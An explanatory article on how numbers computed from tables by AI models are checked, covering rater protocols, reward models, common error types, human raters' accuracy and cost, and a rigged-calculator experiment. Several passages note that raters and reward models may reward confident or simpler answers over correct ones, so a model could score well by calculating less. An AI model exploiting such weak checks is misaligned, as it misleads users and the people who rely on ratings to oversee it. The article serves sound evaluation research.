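# Checking numbers that an AI model has computed from a table

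## What has to be right for a number computed from a table to be correct?

AI models that accept images and files can answer questions about a scanned report, a spreadsheet or an infographic, and many of the numbers in their answers don't appear in the document. For example, someone uploads a page of sales figures and asks how the year went, and the model replies that total sales grew 11.7%. The page gives sales for two years but no growth rate, so the model has calculated the 11.7% from other numbers. The person asking needs that figure to be right, and so does the model's developer, because developers pay people to judge answers like this one and use the judgements in training.

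### Raters and reward models

Developers pay people called raters to judge a model's answers. Some raters work for the developer directly and others for data vendors. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual task, in which the rater sees a prompt with two answers and marks a preference on a scale. The scale might have five points, running from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Some early projects used eight points, which left no option for a tie. Training often uses only which answer the rater preferred.

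Raters judge answers to questions about images in much the same way. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the process for Seed1.5-VL, a model that takes in images and text. Raters started from a ranking proposed by an earlier reward model and compared several answers at once on a five-level scale. They also picked the answer that needed the least editing, and they marked and explained faults such as invented content.

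A reward model is a second model that learns from these judgements to score answers. The most common method, named after Bradley and Terry, turns the gap between two scores into a probability. If r₁ is the score of the answer the rater preferred and r₂ the score of the other, the probability that the preferred answer wins is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The developer then trains the main model to write answers that score highly.

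No term in that formula stands for correctness. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that people make preference judgements under instructions and time pressure, and a rater may reward confidence in a wrong answer. Lambert adds that the chosen answer only has to seem better than the alternative shown, so both can be wrong. Some projects assess correctness separately. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for reward models, experts judged each long answer as correct or incorrect, and their preference decided the label only when both answers were right or both were wrong. Even then, the label is only as reliable as the check used to produce it. A rater who prefers "total sales grew 11.7%" to "total sales grew 10.4%" without calculating the growth is judging style rather than correctness.

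### Printed and computed values

The sales of an invented company, in millions, serve as the example from here on.

| Region | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| North | 48.2 | 55.7 |
| South | 31.5 | 29.8 |
| East | 22.9 | 27.4 |
| West | 17.4 | 21.1 |
| Total | 120.0 | 134.0 |

"North sold 55.7 million in 2025" contains a printed value, a number that appears in a cell of the table. A rater can check it by finding the right row and column and comparing the numbers. "Total sales grew 11.7%" contains a computed value. No cell contains 11.7, so checking it requires a calculation.

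The same sentence can report a printed value or a computed one, depending on the table. In "Total sales reached 134.0 million", the number is a printed value here because the table has a Total row. Without that row, it would have to be computed by adding four cells.

Looking up values is a small part of checking a claim about a table. In *SCITAB*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2023) broke down the work of verifying 100 claims about tables in computer science papers into 476 steps, with an average of 4.76 per claim and a maximum of 11. Retrieving the value of a cell accounted for 20.6% of the steps and comparing two numbers for 19.5%. The rest included subtracting, dividing, ranking and using background knowledge, such as what an abbreviated column heading means.

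The calculations themselves are mostly short. In 2021 Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *FINQA*, had finance professionals write 8,281 questions about company earnings reports, each with its solution as a small program built from ten operations. Division made up 45% of the operations and subtraction 28%. Some 59% of the programs had a single step and another 33% had two. The growth of total sales is a two-step program in this notation, where #0 stands for the result of the first step:

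subtract(134.0, 120.0), divide(#0, 120.0)

### The operations

Eight operations cover most of what a model is likely to compute from a table like this one.

| Operation | Formula | Correct result from the table |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | a + b + … | North and South, 2025: 55.7 + 29.8 = 85.5 million |
| Difference | later − earlier | Total: 134.0 − 120.0 = 14.0 million |
| Percentage change | (later ÷ earlier − 1) × 100 | Total: (134.0 ÷ 120.0 − 1) × 100 = 11.7% |
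| Share | part ÷ whole × 100 | North: 40.2% in 2024, 41.6% in 2025 |
| Percentage points | later percentage − earlier percentage | North's share: 41.6 − 40.2 = 1.4 points |
| Ratio | a ÷ b | North to South, 2025: 55.7 ÷ 29.8 = 1.87 |
| Average | sum ÷ number of items | Regions, 2025: 134.0 ÷ 4 = 33.5 million |
| Rank | 1 + number of items with a larger value | South, 2025: second, behind North |

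The formula for percentage change is the one in *Glossary:Percentage change* (2021) from Eurostat, the statistical office of the European Union. Shares and percentage changes are both special kinds of ratio. *Data aggregation* (2019), a standard from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, defines a share as a ratio whose denominator includes the numerator, and a growth rate as a change divided by the value at the start of the period. The two therefore differ mainly in their denominators, and a finished percentage doesn't show which denominator was used.

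Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages. *Percentages and percentage points*, a style page from Britain's Office for National Statistics, gives the example of 10%, which becomes 9% if it falls by 1 percentage point but 9.9% if it falls by 1%. When North's share of sales rose from 40.2% to 41.6%, it rose by 1.4 percentage points. It is also correct to say that it rose by 3.5%, because 41.6 is 3.5% more than 40.2. Even careful writers confuse the two. Lu and colleagues, for example, give the difference between 57.5% and 50% as 7.5%, when it is 7.5 percentage points, or 15%.

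Averages and ranks can go wrong in less obvious ways. The average here requires dividing by 4, the number of regions, which has to be counted because it isn't in any cell. A rank depends on every row in the column and on the measure used for ranking. West ranks last by 2025 sales but first by growth, at 21.3%, ahead of East (19.7%), North (15.6%) and South (−5.4%).

Plain averaging can also give the wrong growth rate for a group. FAO recommends calculating a group's growth from its totals or from a weighted average of its members' rates. Weighting each region's rate by its 2024 sales gives 11.7% again, exactly the growth of the total. The unweighted mean of the four rates is 12.8% because it counts every region equally, whatever its sales.

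### Five things that must hold

For "total sales grew 11.7%" to be correct, somebody or something has to get five things right.

**The cells are read correctly.** The model has to read 120.0 and 134.0 as the page shows them. Taking 55.7 as 57.5, for example, is a reading error. *TableVista* (Yang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) traces one such error through to the final answer. The question depended on which of two figures was lower, 15.2 for men or 11.8 for women. Reading a simulated phone photo of the table, GPT-5.4 took 11.8 for 15.8, probably because of the 15.2 nearby. Its reasoning after that was sound, but the misread digit led it to choose the men and answer 16.3 instead of 22.9.

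**The model must use the right cells.** Calculating growth in total sales requires the Total row for both years. Using North's row instead, or leaving a region out of a sum, is a selection error. *TABVERSE* (2026) reports that many failed lookups return a plausible cell from the right column but the wrong row, and that counts and sums are often wrong because the model missed a row or counted it twice. Models also make mistakes with summary rows. In *ASTRA* (2026), a study of question answering on complex tables, some models stopped at the first matching label, such as "Total Expenditure", and ignored the period specified in the question.

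**The formula is right.** The 14.0 million has to be divided by the 2024 total, because growth is measured relative to the starting value. Dividing by the 2025 total is a formula error, since it uses the right cells but the wrong operation. The formula also has to handle units correctly. In one question from Chen and colleagues' collection, the model had to work out what percentage a 945.5 million credit facility was of a 1.4 billion one. It divided 945.5 by 1,000 instead of by 1,400, which is 1.4 billion expressed in millions.

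**The arithmetic is right.** 14.0 ÷ 120.0 is 0.11666…, or 11.7% to one decimal place. An arithmetic error is a wrong result from the right operation on the right cells. *ASTRA* found 11 cases in which a model working in plain text retrieved the correct numbers but made a mistake in a long addition of decimals. Models that wrote Python code avoided this problem because the computer did the adding, but they still had four other failures, including using the wrong formula (a sum where the question called for a mean) and treating "1,000" as text.

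**The wording fits the result.** The claim has to describe the change in total sales from 2024 to 2025, in per cent. "Total sales grew 11.7 percentage points" is a wording error, because percentage points measure the change in a percentage and these sales are in millions. Pages on the British government's website made a similar error when they described a rise in National Insurance, a payroll tax, as 1.25% when the rate was going up by 1.25 percentage points. Full Fact's *Government website makes percentage error on National Insurance rise* calculated that someone paying £1,000 at a rate of 12% would pay £1,104.17 at 13.25%. A 1.25% rise would have taken the bill to £1,012.50.

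Wording errors are easy to underrate because tests of AI models seldom count them. The answers in Yang and colleagues' test average 1.4 words, which leaves much less room to misdescribe a number than a full sentence does. Lu and colleagues examined 60 false claims about scientific tables and found a wrong approximation word in 33.3% of them and a wrong calculation result in 41.7%. These claims show how a sentence can go wrong, but a language model produced them by reversing true ones, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often real answers contain such errors.

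### Which errors are common

Models fail more often at selecting the right data from a table than at arithmetic. For *TaTToo* (2025), human experts classified 500 wrong answers to table questions by type of error. Selection errors, as defined here, made up 34.8%: wrong rows (14.8%), wrong columns (10.4%) and incomplete aggregation (9.6%). Unit mismatches accounted for 15.0% and miscalculation for 11.2%. A scoring model had picked each of these answers as the best of several attempts, which may have filtered out cruder mistakes.

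Yang and colleagues sorted 100 errors from two models and found a similar pattern: 54% came from misunderstanding the table's structure, 29% from reasoning and calculation, 12% from visual perception, and only 4% from misreading text alone.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *WildTableBench*, found that reading errors made up a larger share of the mistakes. For nearly all the models they examined, most mistakes came from failing to find or read the right cell. The most likely reason for the disagreement is that Yang and colleagues generated their table images by computer, whereas Huang and colleagues collected 402 screenshots, scans and photographs that people had posted online.

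### Why scans, charts and infographics are harder

A model receives the digits in a spreadsheet file as exact text, which prevents most reading errors, but it can still select the wrong number. *AIDABench* (2026) describes a spreadsheet with a header spanning several rows, in which the correct figure for one region's general high schools was 800. The model misaligned the header, failed several times to locate the cell with code, and then reported 4000 from an auxiliary summary.

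When a table is given as a picture, the model may misread the digits. Blur, skew and compression can make a 5 look like a 6, and merged cells or faint lines can make it harder to match a number to its labels. Of 21 models tested on Huang and colleagues' 928 questions, Gemini 3 Pro did best, with 67.9% correct, and no other model reached 50%. Gemini 3 Pro scored lower on reading and locating cells (62.8%) than on numerical questions (71.9%), so a model that calculates well can still get a lookup wrong, even one that takes a rater a few seconds.

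The number of cells matters too. Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.7% when a question needed one cell and 57.3% when it needed more than 30. Some decline is unavoidable. If a model gets each cell right 99 times in 100, and its mistakes are independent, it will get both cells right 98% of the time when it needs two, and all of them right only 74% of the time when it needs 30. Growth calculated from the Total row needs only two cells, so it is fairly safe by this measure. Models also generally retrieved cells best near the top left of a spreadsheet image and did worse further down and to the right, though several models improved slightly at the bottom edge, where totals usually are.

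An experiment by Yang and colleagues separates the difficulty of selecting the right cells from the other difficulties. When they blanked out cells that the question did not need, GPT-5.4 had fewer wrong cells to choose from, and its accuracy rose from 73.6% to 84.8%. Cutting the table into separate blocks lowered accuracy to 68.8%.

Charts and infographics may have no cells. The model has to estimate the value of an unlabeled bar from the axis, and an infographic can scatter related figures among icons and captions, with no row to connect them. Accuracy still depends in large part on how well the model reads text. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* shows that accuracy on a chart test and on an infographic test rose as the model's text-reading loss fell during training. The fitted line is about 50% steeper for infographics than for charts. This is a correlation within one model's training,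 but it fits what one would expect of pages that mix small print with pictures.

### Why the answer often shows only the last step

When someone asks how much sales grew, a short reply gives only the growth, though the model may have done a good deal of work to compute it. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 averaged 72.1% when it had to answer immediately and 95.6% when it could reason step by step first, which is good reason to let a model write out its steps. But the steps need not appear in the reply. Seed1.5-VL produces its reasoning and its solution as separate parts, and in training its developers removed the reasoning before the reward model scored the answer, so that the model would be free to explore different ways of thinking. As a result, a misread cell in the reasoning can affect the score only by changing the solution.

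A rater who sees only "total sales grew 11.7%" can judge just one of the five conditions by reading, the wording, and only in part. The rater has to find the two cells, choose the denominator and do the division themselves. "Total sales grew from 120.0 to 134.0 million, or 11.7%" is a few words longer but much easier to check, because the rater can look up both figures in the table and then has only one calculation to do.

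## What are raters told to do with computed numbers, and how well do they do it?

Instructions differ on whether a rater has to recompute a value such as the 11.7% growth in total sales. Some projects require raters to redo every calculation. Others limit how much effort raters spend and let them mark a number as "not checkable" when checking would take too long. Several describe the errors to look for and let the rater decide whether to calculate.

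### Recompute every step

The strictest instructions come from projects that label solutions to mathematics problems. For *MathDebugger* (2025), a collection of faulty mathematics questions and answers, 30 graduate students in science and engineering had to solve each question before judging whether it was sound. They could use calculators and reference materials only as aids. When an answer was wrong, they looked for the earliest error that invalidated it. Two reviewers checked every label, and the project dropped the work of annotators whose accuracy fell below 90%.

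*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues at Salesforce AI Research, 2025) includes the instructions given to 52 raters who judged AI models' solutions to olympiad problems one step at a time. Most of the raters had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. They could mark a step correct only if it followed from the earlier steps and contained no computational mistake, even in simple addition. If the model wrote that a second case followed by a similar argument, the rater had to confirm that it did. Raters had an official solution and could use Python, Wolfram Mathematica, the internet and language models.

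Raters also had to mark a step wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake. In the example that Pandit and colleagues gave them, a solution states that 1 + 1 = 3 and then adds 5 to get 8. Both steps count as incorrect, even though the second addition is correct in itself. In the sales table, a model that misread 134.0 as 143.0 but did the arithmetic correctly would calculate growth of 19.2%. A rater following this rule would mark the reading, the subtraction and the division wrong. The rule stops raters from passing an answer just because each line follows from the one before, but the labels don't distinguish one misread number from three separate mistakes.

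These instructions are for mathematics problems rather than tables. Pandit and colleagues left out any problem that depended on an image, so their raters never had to find a number in a scan. The raters also had written steps to judge, which short answers about tables often lack.

*FEVEROUS* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021) required raters to highlight the sentences or table cells that settled each of the 87,026 claims they judged against Wikipedia. If a claim said that a country had won the most gold medals, the rater had to highlight every cell in the column. Before submitting, the rater saw the highlighted cells and the verdict together on a confirmation screen. Under the highlighting rule, a rater who accepted "West grew fastest" would have to highlight all eight regional figures in the sales table. A supervisor could then see whether the rater had looked at enough of the table to calculate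 the four growth rates, but not whether the rater had calculated them.

### Recompute up to a limit

The fullest published protocol for checking text written from data is for sports reports. In *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, Thomson and Reiter (2020) asked people to check basketball reports that computer programs had written from box scores, the tables of statistics for a game. The reports averaged 289 words and contained both values printed in the box score, such as a player's points, and computed values, such as the half-time score. The box score gives points for each quarter, so checking a half-time score means adding two cells for each team.

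Three raters separately marked every error in each text, put it into one of six categories (number, name, word, context, not checkable or other) and supplied a correction. For a computed number, the correction is the hardest step. In one worked example, the text has the Memphis Grizzlies leading 59–42 at half-time, and the corrections are 46 and 52. A rater might suspect the 59 without doing any arithmetic, but has to add the quarter scores or find the sum elsewhere to correct it to 46.

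Thomson and Reiter told raters to mark statements that were untrue in the real world, whether or not the program's input covered them, and let them use any website or tool they knew. They thought this was closer to what readers care about, and easier for people who already know the sport. Raters may therefore be able to look up a value that the program had to compute, if a statistics site lists it. Raters checking an answer about a private spreadsheet can't do this.

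The "not checkable" category covers both claims for which no data exist, such as what the players were worried about, and claims that would take a long time to check, such as how many points a player had scored by the middle of the season. Thomson and Reiter did not want raters to spend that long on a single error.

They made the limit exact a year later, when they ran a competition for methods of finding such errors. Raters were to look at no more than four earlier games (Thomson and Reiter, 2021, in *Generation Challenges*). They could therefore check one text's claim that a player "combined for 37 points in the last two games" (the true figure was 33), but not "he is averaging 19 points on the season so far". The usual sources give figures for single games and for whole seasons, so a rater would have to collect the points from every game up to that date and average them. The rule thus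 made averages for the season so far uncheckable, although the data existed and the arithmetic was easy. In the 60 texts that the competitors received as training data, the raters marked 37 statements as not checkable.

A statement marked this way counts as a mistake even if it is true. This rule did little harm with these programs, because they had no access to the earlier games and Thomson and Reiter found that such statements usually seemed to be wrong. The rule would be worse for a model that had the whole season's data, because a correct average would count as a mistake if it took a rater too long to confirm.

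### No rule about calculating

In other projects, the written rules cover kinds of error rather than how to find them. For *FreshTab*, Onderková, Plátek and colleagues (2025) paid crowd workers to highlight errors in sentences that language models had written about Wikipedia tables. The workers labelled each error as incorrect, not checkable, misleading or other. The paper's main text gives no rule for numbers that a worker would have to calculate, though checking some sentences clearly required calculation. To check "3 episodes have ratings above 16%", for example, a worker has to go down a whole column and count.

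The same study shows that a model can make fewer errors by calculating less. The workers found fewer errors in sentences about new tables than in sentences about an older, widely used set, partly because the models wrote simple statements about the new tables, such as "France is in qualifying group D", which anyone can confirm by looking. An error count that ignores how many computed values a text contains will favour texts with fewer of them.

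Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026), in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, used a similar set of categories for texts about weather, phones, ice hockey and other subjects. They considered the task too complex for crowd workers, so three researchers from the project did it. Under the written protocol, the raters had to find every error, mark its exact words and choose a category, with no mention of calculation. They could label a statement "not checkable" if the data neither confirmed nor contradicted it, but had no separate allowance for statements that were merely slow to check. If the data contained every game of a season, they would have to call the season average right or wrong, whereas a rater with the four-game limit would call it uncheckable. The same label can therefore mean different things in the two projects, which matters to anybody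 combining their results.

The guidelines in *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), which compares how well people and language models mark errors, allow rounded values in weather forecasts, such as 11°C where the data have 10.71°C. A more consequential rule is that annotators should skip an annotation when unsure. This is a sensible way to avoid marking correct text as wrong, but when annotators mark only errors, an unmarked number counts as correct. A rater who works out that 11.7% is correct therefore leaves the same record as one who gives up halfway through the calculation.

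A simple remedy would be to give raters a third mark for numbers they have confirmed by calculation. None of the protocols described here has such a mark for individual numbers, though the cell highlighting used by Aly and colleagues comes closest.

### How well the basketball raters did

Thomson and Reiter recruited raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and at first got careless work or none. They then accepted only highly rated workers who had a US bachelor's degree and could find at least 70% of the known errors in a test text. Of the 18 people who took the test, 10 made no effort, four tried but failed, and four passed. Three of those who passed accepted the job, all of them men who regularly watched or played basketball.

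The three raters found 418 errors in 21 texts, about 20 in each. An error counted only if at least two of them marked it. Wrong numbers were the largest group, with 184, followed by 105 wrong names and 80 wrong words.

All three raters agreed on the category for 124 of the 184 wrong numbers. For another 18, two raters agreed and the third marked an error but put it in a different category. For the remaining 42 (23%), one rater, not necessarily the same one each time, did not mark the number at all. Thomson and Reiter looked at disagreements of this sort and concluded that most were real errors that a rater had missed.

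It is possible to estimate from these figures how often a single rater catches a wrong number. Let p be that detection rate, and suppose that the raters are equally good and miss errors independently. All three will then mark a given error with probability p³, and exactly two will mark it with probability 3p²(1 − p). The observed counts are 142 and 42, so

3(1 − p) / p = 42 / 142

which gives p ≈ 0.91. On the same assumptions, about four more wrong numbers got past at least two raters and never entered the count. Four is probably too low. Raters are unlikely to miss errors independently, because a total that is tedious to work out is tedious for all of them.

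A detection rate of about 91% is good, but it averages easy and hard numbers. Thomson and Reiter distinguish numbers that a program copied wrongly from numbers that it calculated wrongly. Both were common among the 474 number errors in the competition's training texts, but Thomson and Reiter don't give separate counts. The detection rate for computed values alone is therefore unknown and could well be lower. The records also don't show why a rater left a number unmarked. The rater may have added wrongly or never tried, and people often accept a number without checking it when they don't have to.

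The categories also hide some errors that involve calculation. A player has a "double-double" after reaching ten or more in exactly two of five statistics, so the rater has to check five cells and count. Raters recorded a misused "double-double" as a wrong word, which happened 23 times in the 60 training texts. The categories could hide selection errors too. If a text gave one player's points and rebounds to another, raters had to choose the correction with the fewest changes, so they recorded one wrong name instead of two wrong numbers.

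Raters who were careful and good at looking up figures could still disagree about the correct version of a sentence, because they differed over which row of the table it was about. One sentence gave a long string of statistics for "Dwyane Dragic", a player who doesn't exist. Two raters took him to be Goran Dragic and marked seven errors. The third took him to be Lou Williams and marked nine, because more of the numbers were then wrong.

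The three programs that generated these texts date from 2017 to 2020 and made far more mistakes than current models do. When Song and colleagues' three researchers checked texts from a model with 32 billion parameters, they found an average of 0.42 to 1.25 errors per text, depending on the subject, even though the sample was chosen to include errors. Raters who find a mistake in every other sentence have good reason to keep checking, so the basketball results don't show whether the same raters would stay as careful through twenty nearly perfect texts.

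Reliability can also be measured by how well raters agree with each other. Song and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.90 for the average number of errors per system, but only 0.58 for the number of errors in a single text and 0.37 for the exact words that were wrong. For factual errors alone, which include wrong numbers, the values were 0.81, 0.55 and 0.37. Averages are enough for deciding which of two systems is better, but a reward model learns from judgements of individual answers, where agreement was much weaker.

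### One rater with software

Four teams entered the competition, three of them with fully automatic methods. The fourth, from Laval University, submitted an automatic method and a hybrid, in which software highlighted suspicious words and one person then checked the text using the highlights. The software compared names and numbers with the rows and columns of the box score and used a trained classifier for other errors. Thomson and Reiter report that the hybrid was much quicker than their own protocol.

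They scored every method against the three raters' list of 622 mistakes in 30 new texts. Recall is the share of listed mistakes that a method found, so recall for number mistakes is the detection rate. Precision is the share of a method's flags that were on the list.

| Kind of mistake | Software alone: recall | Software alone: precision | With one person: recall | With one person: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
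| Number | 0.442 | 0.351 | 0.862 | 0.881 |
| Name | 0.594 | 0.787 | 0.920 | 0.938 |
| Word | 0.357 | 0.137 | 0.679 | 0.731 |
| Not checkable | 0.500 | 0.190 | 0.237 | 0.391 |
| All | 0.503 | 0.334 | 0.841 | 0.879 |

One person working with assistance had a recall of 0.862 on numbers, fairly close to the three-rater standard. Some of the difference may come from errors in the standard, which was set by majority vote.

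In the "not checkable" row, adding a person oddly made recall worse. The software alone found half of these statements, but the hybrid found fewer than a quarter. Precision rose, which suggests that the person rejected many of the software's flags, including correct ones. Perhaps the person disagreed with the other three raters about when a check is too slow. If so, "not checkable" is a poor label to leave to individual judgement, and a fixed limit such as four games needs examples.

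All the automatic methods missed 84 of the 622 mistakes. Thomson and Reiter sorted these by the kind of sentence they appeared in:

- 27 were in simple statements, such as one that gave a player somebody else's statistics.
- 26 were in comparisons of two teams, including a claim that the Nets got off to a quick start by "out-scoring the Kings 28-28".
- 14 were in claims that somebody was the "only other" player to reach a certain score, which requires a check of every teammate.
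- 11 needed data from outside the game, and eight of those were averages over earlier games.
- 6 misdescribed a group of players.

Only 8% of the 84 were plain numbers, compared with 33% of the full list. In the Nets example, both 28s are right, so a program that looks up each number will find no error. The mistake is the word "out-scoring", which can be caught only by comparing the two numbers. These results are from 2021 and are out of date as a measure of what software can do, but human raters can still learn from them that a sentence may be wrong even when every number in it matches the table.

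### How accurately people calculate

The basketball raters looked for faults in a text. In other studies, people worked out the answer to a question, as a rater does when recomputing a value.

Chen and colleagues wrote questions about company reports, most of which need only one or two operations. To check the reference answers, they had two finance professionals who had not written them answer 200 of the questions and show their steps. The professionals got 92.25% and 90.06% of the results right, an average of 91.16%. Their steps matched the reference less often, 87.49% of the time, partly because a question can have more than one valid solution.

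Workers on Mechanical Turk averaged 50.68% on the same kind of question. They were in the United States, had completed at least 3,000 tasks with approval ratings of 95% or more, and were paid the same $2 per question as the professionals. Two workers given the same question agreed only about 60% of the time. Their main difficulty was probably knowing which figures a financial term refers to and which formula it calls for, since it cannot have been dividing one number by another. That would make these mostly selection and formula errors.

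With error rates this high, a rater's first result is not a safe basis for marking a model wrong, though the rater can go back and look for the cause of a disagreement. Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 answers right, and a professional who is right 91% of the time recomputes them all without looking at the model's results. The professional will disagree with the model on the five wrong answers, unless both happen to make the same mistake, but also on eight or nine of the right ones. Most of the disagreements would then be the professional's mistakes. A crowd worker who is right 51% of the time would disagree with about 47 of the right answers. The professionals' real error rate may be lower, since some of their apparent mistakes could be faults in the reference answers.

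Reference materials help a great deal. In *FinanceMATH*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave 50 finance problems to two people with the CFA, a professional qualification for investment analysts, and two people without financial expertise. The problems typically need about five operations and college-level knowledge. The participants first had three hours to work without books or the internet, and could then use both to correct their mistakes.

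| | Without references | With references |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 76% and 70% (average 73%) | 94% and 90% (average 92%) |
| Non-experts | 54% and 62% (average 58%) | 86% and 82% (average 84%) |

The non-experts with references did better than the experts had done without them. Between the two rounds, the experts corrected about 70% of their mistakes and the non-experts about 62%. The references don't explain all of the improvement, because the second round was also a second attempt at the same problems. The test had only four participants, and only 40.2% of the problems in the whole collection include a table. But the size of the gain suggests that a project would benefit from defining terms for its raters, such as which denominator a "margin" uses, before it looks for more qualified raters.

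Judging a finished claim is closer to a rater's job. Lu and colleagues had one trained annotator check claims about tables in computer science papers. The annotator scored about 92 out of 100 on 40 claims that were either true or false, but 84.73 on 60 claims that could be true, false or impossible to settle from the table. The scores are macro-F1, which combines recall and precision and weights each type of claim equally. This is one person on a small sample, but the lower score fits the basketball results. People find it harder to say that a claim can't be checked than to say that it is wrong.

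Raters also make a simpler mistake with long tables, which is to miscount. Aly and colleagues had two or three people judge each claim in about a tenth of their collection and studied the disagreements. In some, one person had judged the claim true and the other false because one of them had slightly miscounted a large number of cells. They don't report how often this happened. Even an error of one can matter, since a rater who counts 22 medal-winning countries will reject a true claim that there were 23.

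More often, raters who disagreed had consulted different evidence. Overall agreement on the verdict was 0.65 on the kappa scale, which corrects for chance. It was 0.92 among pairs who had highlighted identical evidence, but only 42% of pairs had done so. These raters could search all of Wikipedia, so they had far more opportunity to diverge than someone with a single page. In an earlier project that gave annotators the right table at the start, agreement was 0.75. People, like models, seem to have trouble choosing the right cells. It helps if an answer shows the figures it used, but a rater who looks only at those will not notice one that the model left out.

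All these figures come from people who had been selected in some way. Aly and colleagues trained 100 candidates on two sets of ten examples and accepted 54% of the candidates. Chen and colleagues interviewed every professional who wrote questions for them. A project that recruits quickly without testing anyone should expect results closer to the crowd workers' 51% than to the professionals' 91%, at least for material that needs specialist knowledge.

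### What the labels cost

Thomson and Reiter paid each rater $8 per text, aiming for about $20 an hour. Amazon's 20% fee brought the cost of three raters to $28.80, so they estimated that checking a 300-word text costs about $30. Each rater needed 20 to 30 minutes, and one of the researchers spent another 30 minutes combining the three sets of marks. They also tried five raters per text, which cost considerably more and hardly changed the results.

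Labelling every step of a difficult solution takes much longer. Pandit and colleagues report over 500 hours of work for 1,860 steps in 200 solutions, or about 16 minutes per step. A solution took 90 minutes to grade and 63 minutes to review on average, and the longest took up to four hours.

| Project | Work | Time | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson and Reiter | Find and correct errors in a 300-word text | 20 to 30 minutes for each of three raters | About $30 in total |
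| Lu and colleagues | Judge one claim about a table | About 2 minutes | $0.37 |
| Chen and colleagues | Write one financial question and its solution | About 3½ minutes, judging by average hourly pay | $2 |
| Pandit and colleagues | Grade and review one olympiad solution | 153 minutes | Not stated |
| *MathDebugger* | Label the whole collection | Two months | About $50,000 |

A step in a table calculation should take far less time to check than a step in an olympiad proof. The claims that Lu and colleagues collected need nearly five steps on average, and their annotator took about two minutes per claim, or roughly 25 seconds per step. A rater could check the growth in total sales at that pace. But an answer with ten computed values would take about 20 minutes, which is a long time for a rater who has to choose between two such answers.

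The cost per error found also depends on how many errors the text contains. The basketball protocol cost about $1.50 per error with 20 errors per text. With one error per text, it would cost about $30 per error, because raters have to check a nearly correct text just as thoroughly.

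## Do people recompute when nobody makes them?

People mostly don't recompute, judging by the few experiments on the question. When researchers ask people to calculate an answer, finance professionals get about 91% right and crowd workers about 51%. But a rater who isn't asked to calculate already has the model's number and can accept it in a few seconds. The clearest evidence of what people do in that situation comes from students using a calculator that researchers had programmed to give wrong answers.

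### The rigged calculator

LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019), in *When calculators lie*, told undergraduates that they were helping to test a tutoring program. The students answered mathematics questions on a computer, and an on-screen calculator appeared for six of the questions. They had unlimited time, and nobody told them to use or check the calculator. In the first study, the calculator worked normally for half of the students and gave the other half wrong results on the third and fifth questions, so those students had seen it work before it first went wrong.

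The researchers looked for three signs of suspicion:

- The student wrote at the end of the session that something was wrong with the calculator.
- The student typed in the whole calculation, saw the wrong result and entered the correct answer anyway.
- The student typed in the calculation at least twice, although the calculator gave the same wrong result every time.

A student who overrode the calculator or retyped the calculation counted as suspicious on that problem. This measure is generous because it includes students who retyped the calculation and then submitted the wrong answer. It excludes students who didn't use the calculator for the problem.

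In Study 1, 120 of the 240 students at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette had a faulty calculator that added 15% to the correct answer and rounded the result. For 1994 − 1942 it showed 60 instead of 52, and 20 of 94 users were suspicious. For 6,766 ÷ 12 it showed 648 instead of 563.83, and 8 of 109 were suspicious. Only four of the 120 mentioned a problem at the end. Retyping a calculation is a good sign of doubt, because students with the working calculator almost never did it.

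LaCour and colleagues thought the errors might have been too subtle. They tested larger ones on 61 people, adding 30%, 60%, 90% or 120% to the correct answer, and only the largest made many more people suspicious. Study 2, with 120 students at Texas Tech University, therefore used the 120% error. The calculator now gave 114 for 1994 − 1942 and about 1,240 for 6,766 ÷ 12. In two new problems, its answer broke a basic rule of arithmetic. It showed −63 for −9 × −7, and 3.45 for 0.5 × 0.9, although the product of two numbers between 0 and 1 can't exceed 1.

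Study 3 repeated Study 2 with 122 new students and a prize for doing well.

| Calculation | Suspicious, Study 1 | Suspicious, Study 2 | Suspicious, Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 − 1942 = 52 | 20 of 94 (21%) | 53 of 87 (61%) | 53 of 96 (55%) |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 = 563.83 | 8 of 109 (7%) | 16 of 110 (15%) | 28 of 94 (30%) |
| −9 × −7 = 63 | – | 42 of 72 (58%) | 29 of 75 (39%) |
| 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | – | 26 of 99 (26%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |

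Some students were given the division problem as a tuition question, which asked how much each credit hour costs if 12 cost $6,766. At $1,240 an hour, the bill would be $14,880, more than twice the amount in the question. In Study 2, 94 of the 110 users, including those who saw only the bare numbers, showed no sign of noticing.

Two percentages in the paper's Study 3 results don't match their counts. The paper gives 28 of 94 as 38.30%, which is the percentage for 36 of 94, and 53 of 96 as 52.21% instead of 55.2%. Either the counts or the percentages are wrong, and apparently nobody recalculated them before publication.

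### What made students suspicious

People can notice a wrong result by checking it deliberately, for example by estimating the answer first, but LaCour and colleagues cite earlier research in which students rarely did this. If people don't check, they notice an error only when something about the result catches their attention. The experiments varied several things that might help them notice.

One predictor of suspicion was numeracy, or skill with numbers, which the researchers measured with 28 questions on topics such as risk, fractions, probability and estimation. More numerate students were more likely to be suspicious in all three studies. In the statistical models, each extra correct answer raised the odds of suspicion by about 22% in Study 1 and 13% in Study 2. Numeracy made no detectable difference to whether students used the calculator, and even those who could have done 1994 −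 1942 in their heads tended to type it in.

Wording mattered too. Half of the students saw bare calculations, and the others saw the same calculations as everyday questions, such as how old a grandmother born in 1942 was in 1994. In Study 1 this made no clear difference, perhaps because 60 is a plausible age for a grandmother. In Study 2, the everyday wording made the odds of suspicion about eight times as high. The researchers compared the studies and found that the larger error had little effect on students who saw bare numbers. The students who noticed it were mainly those who could compare it with something they knew, such as how long people live.

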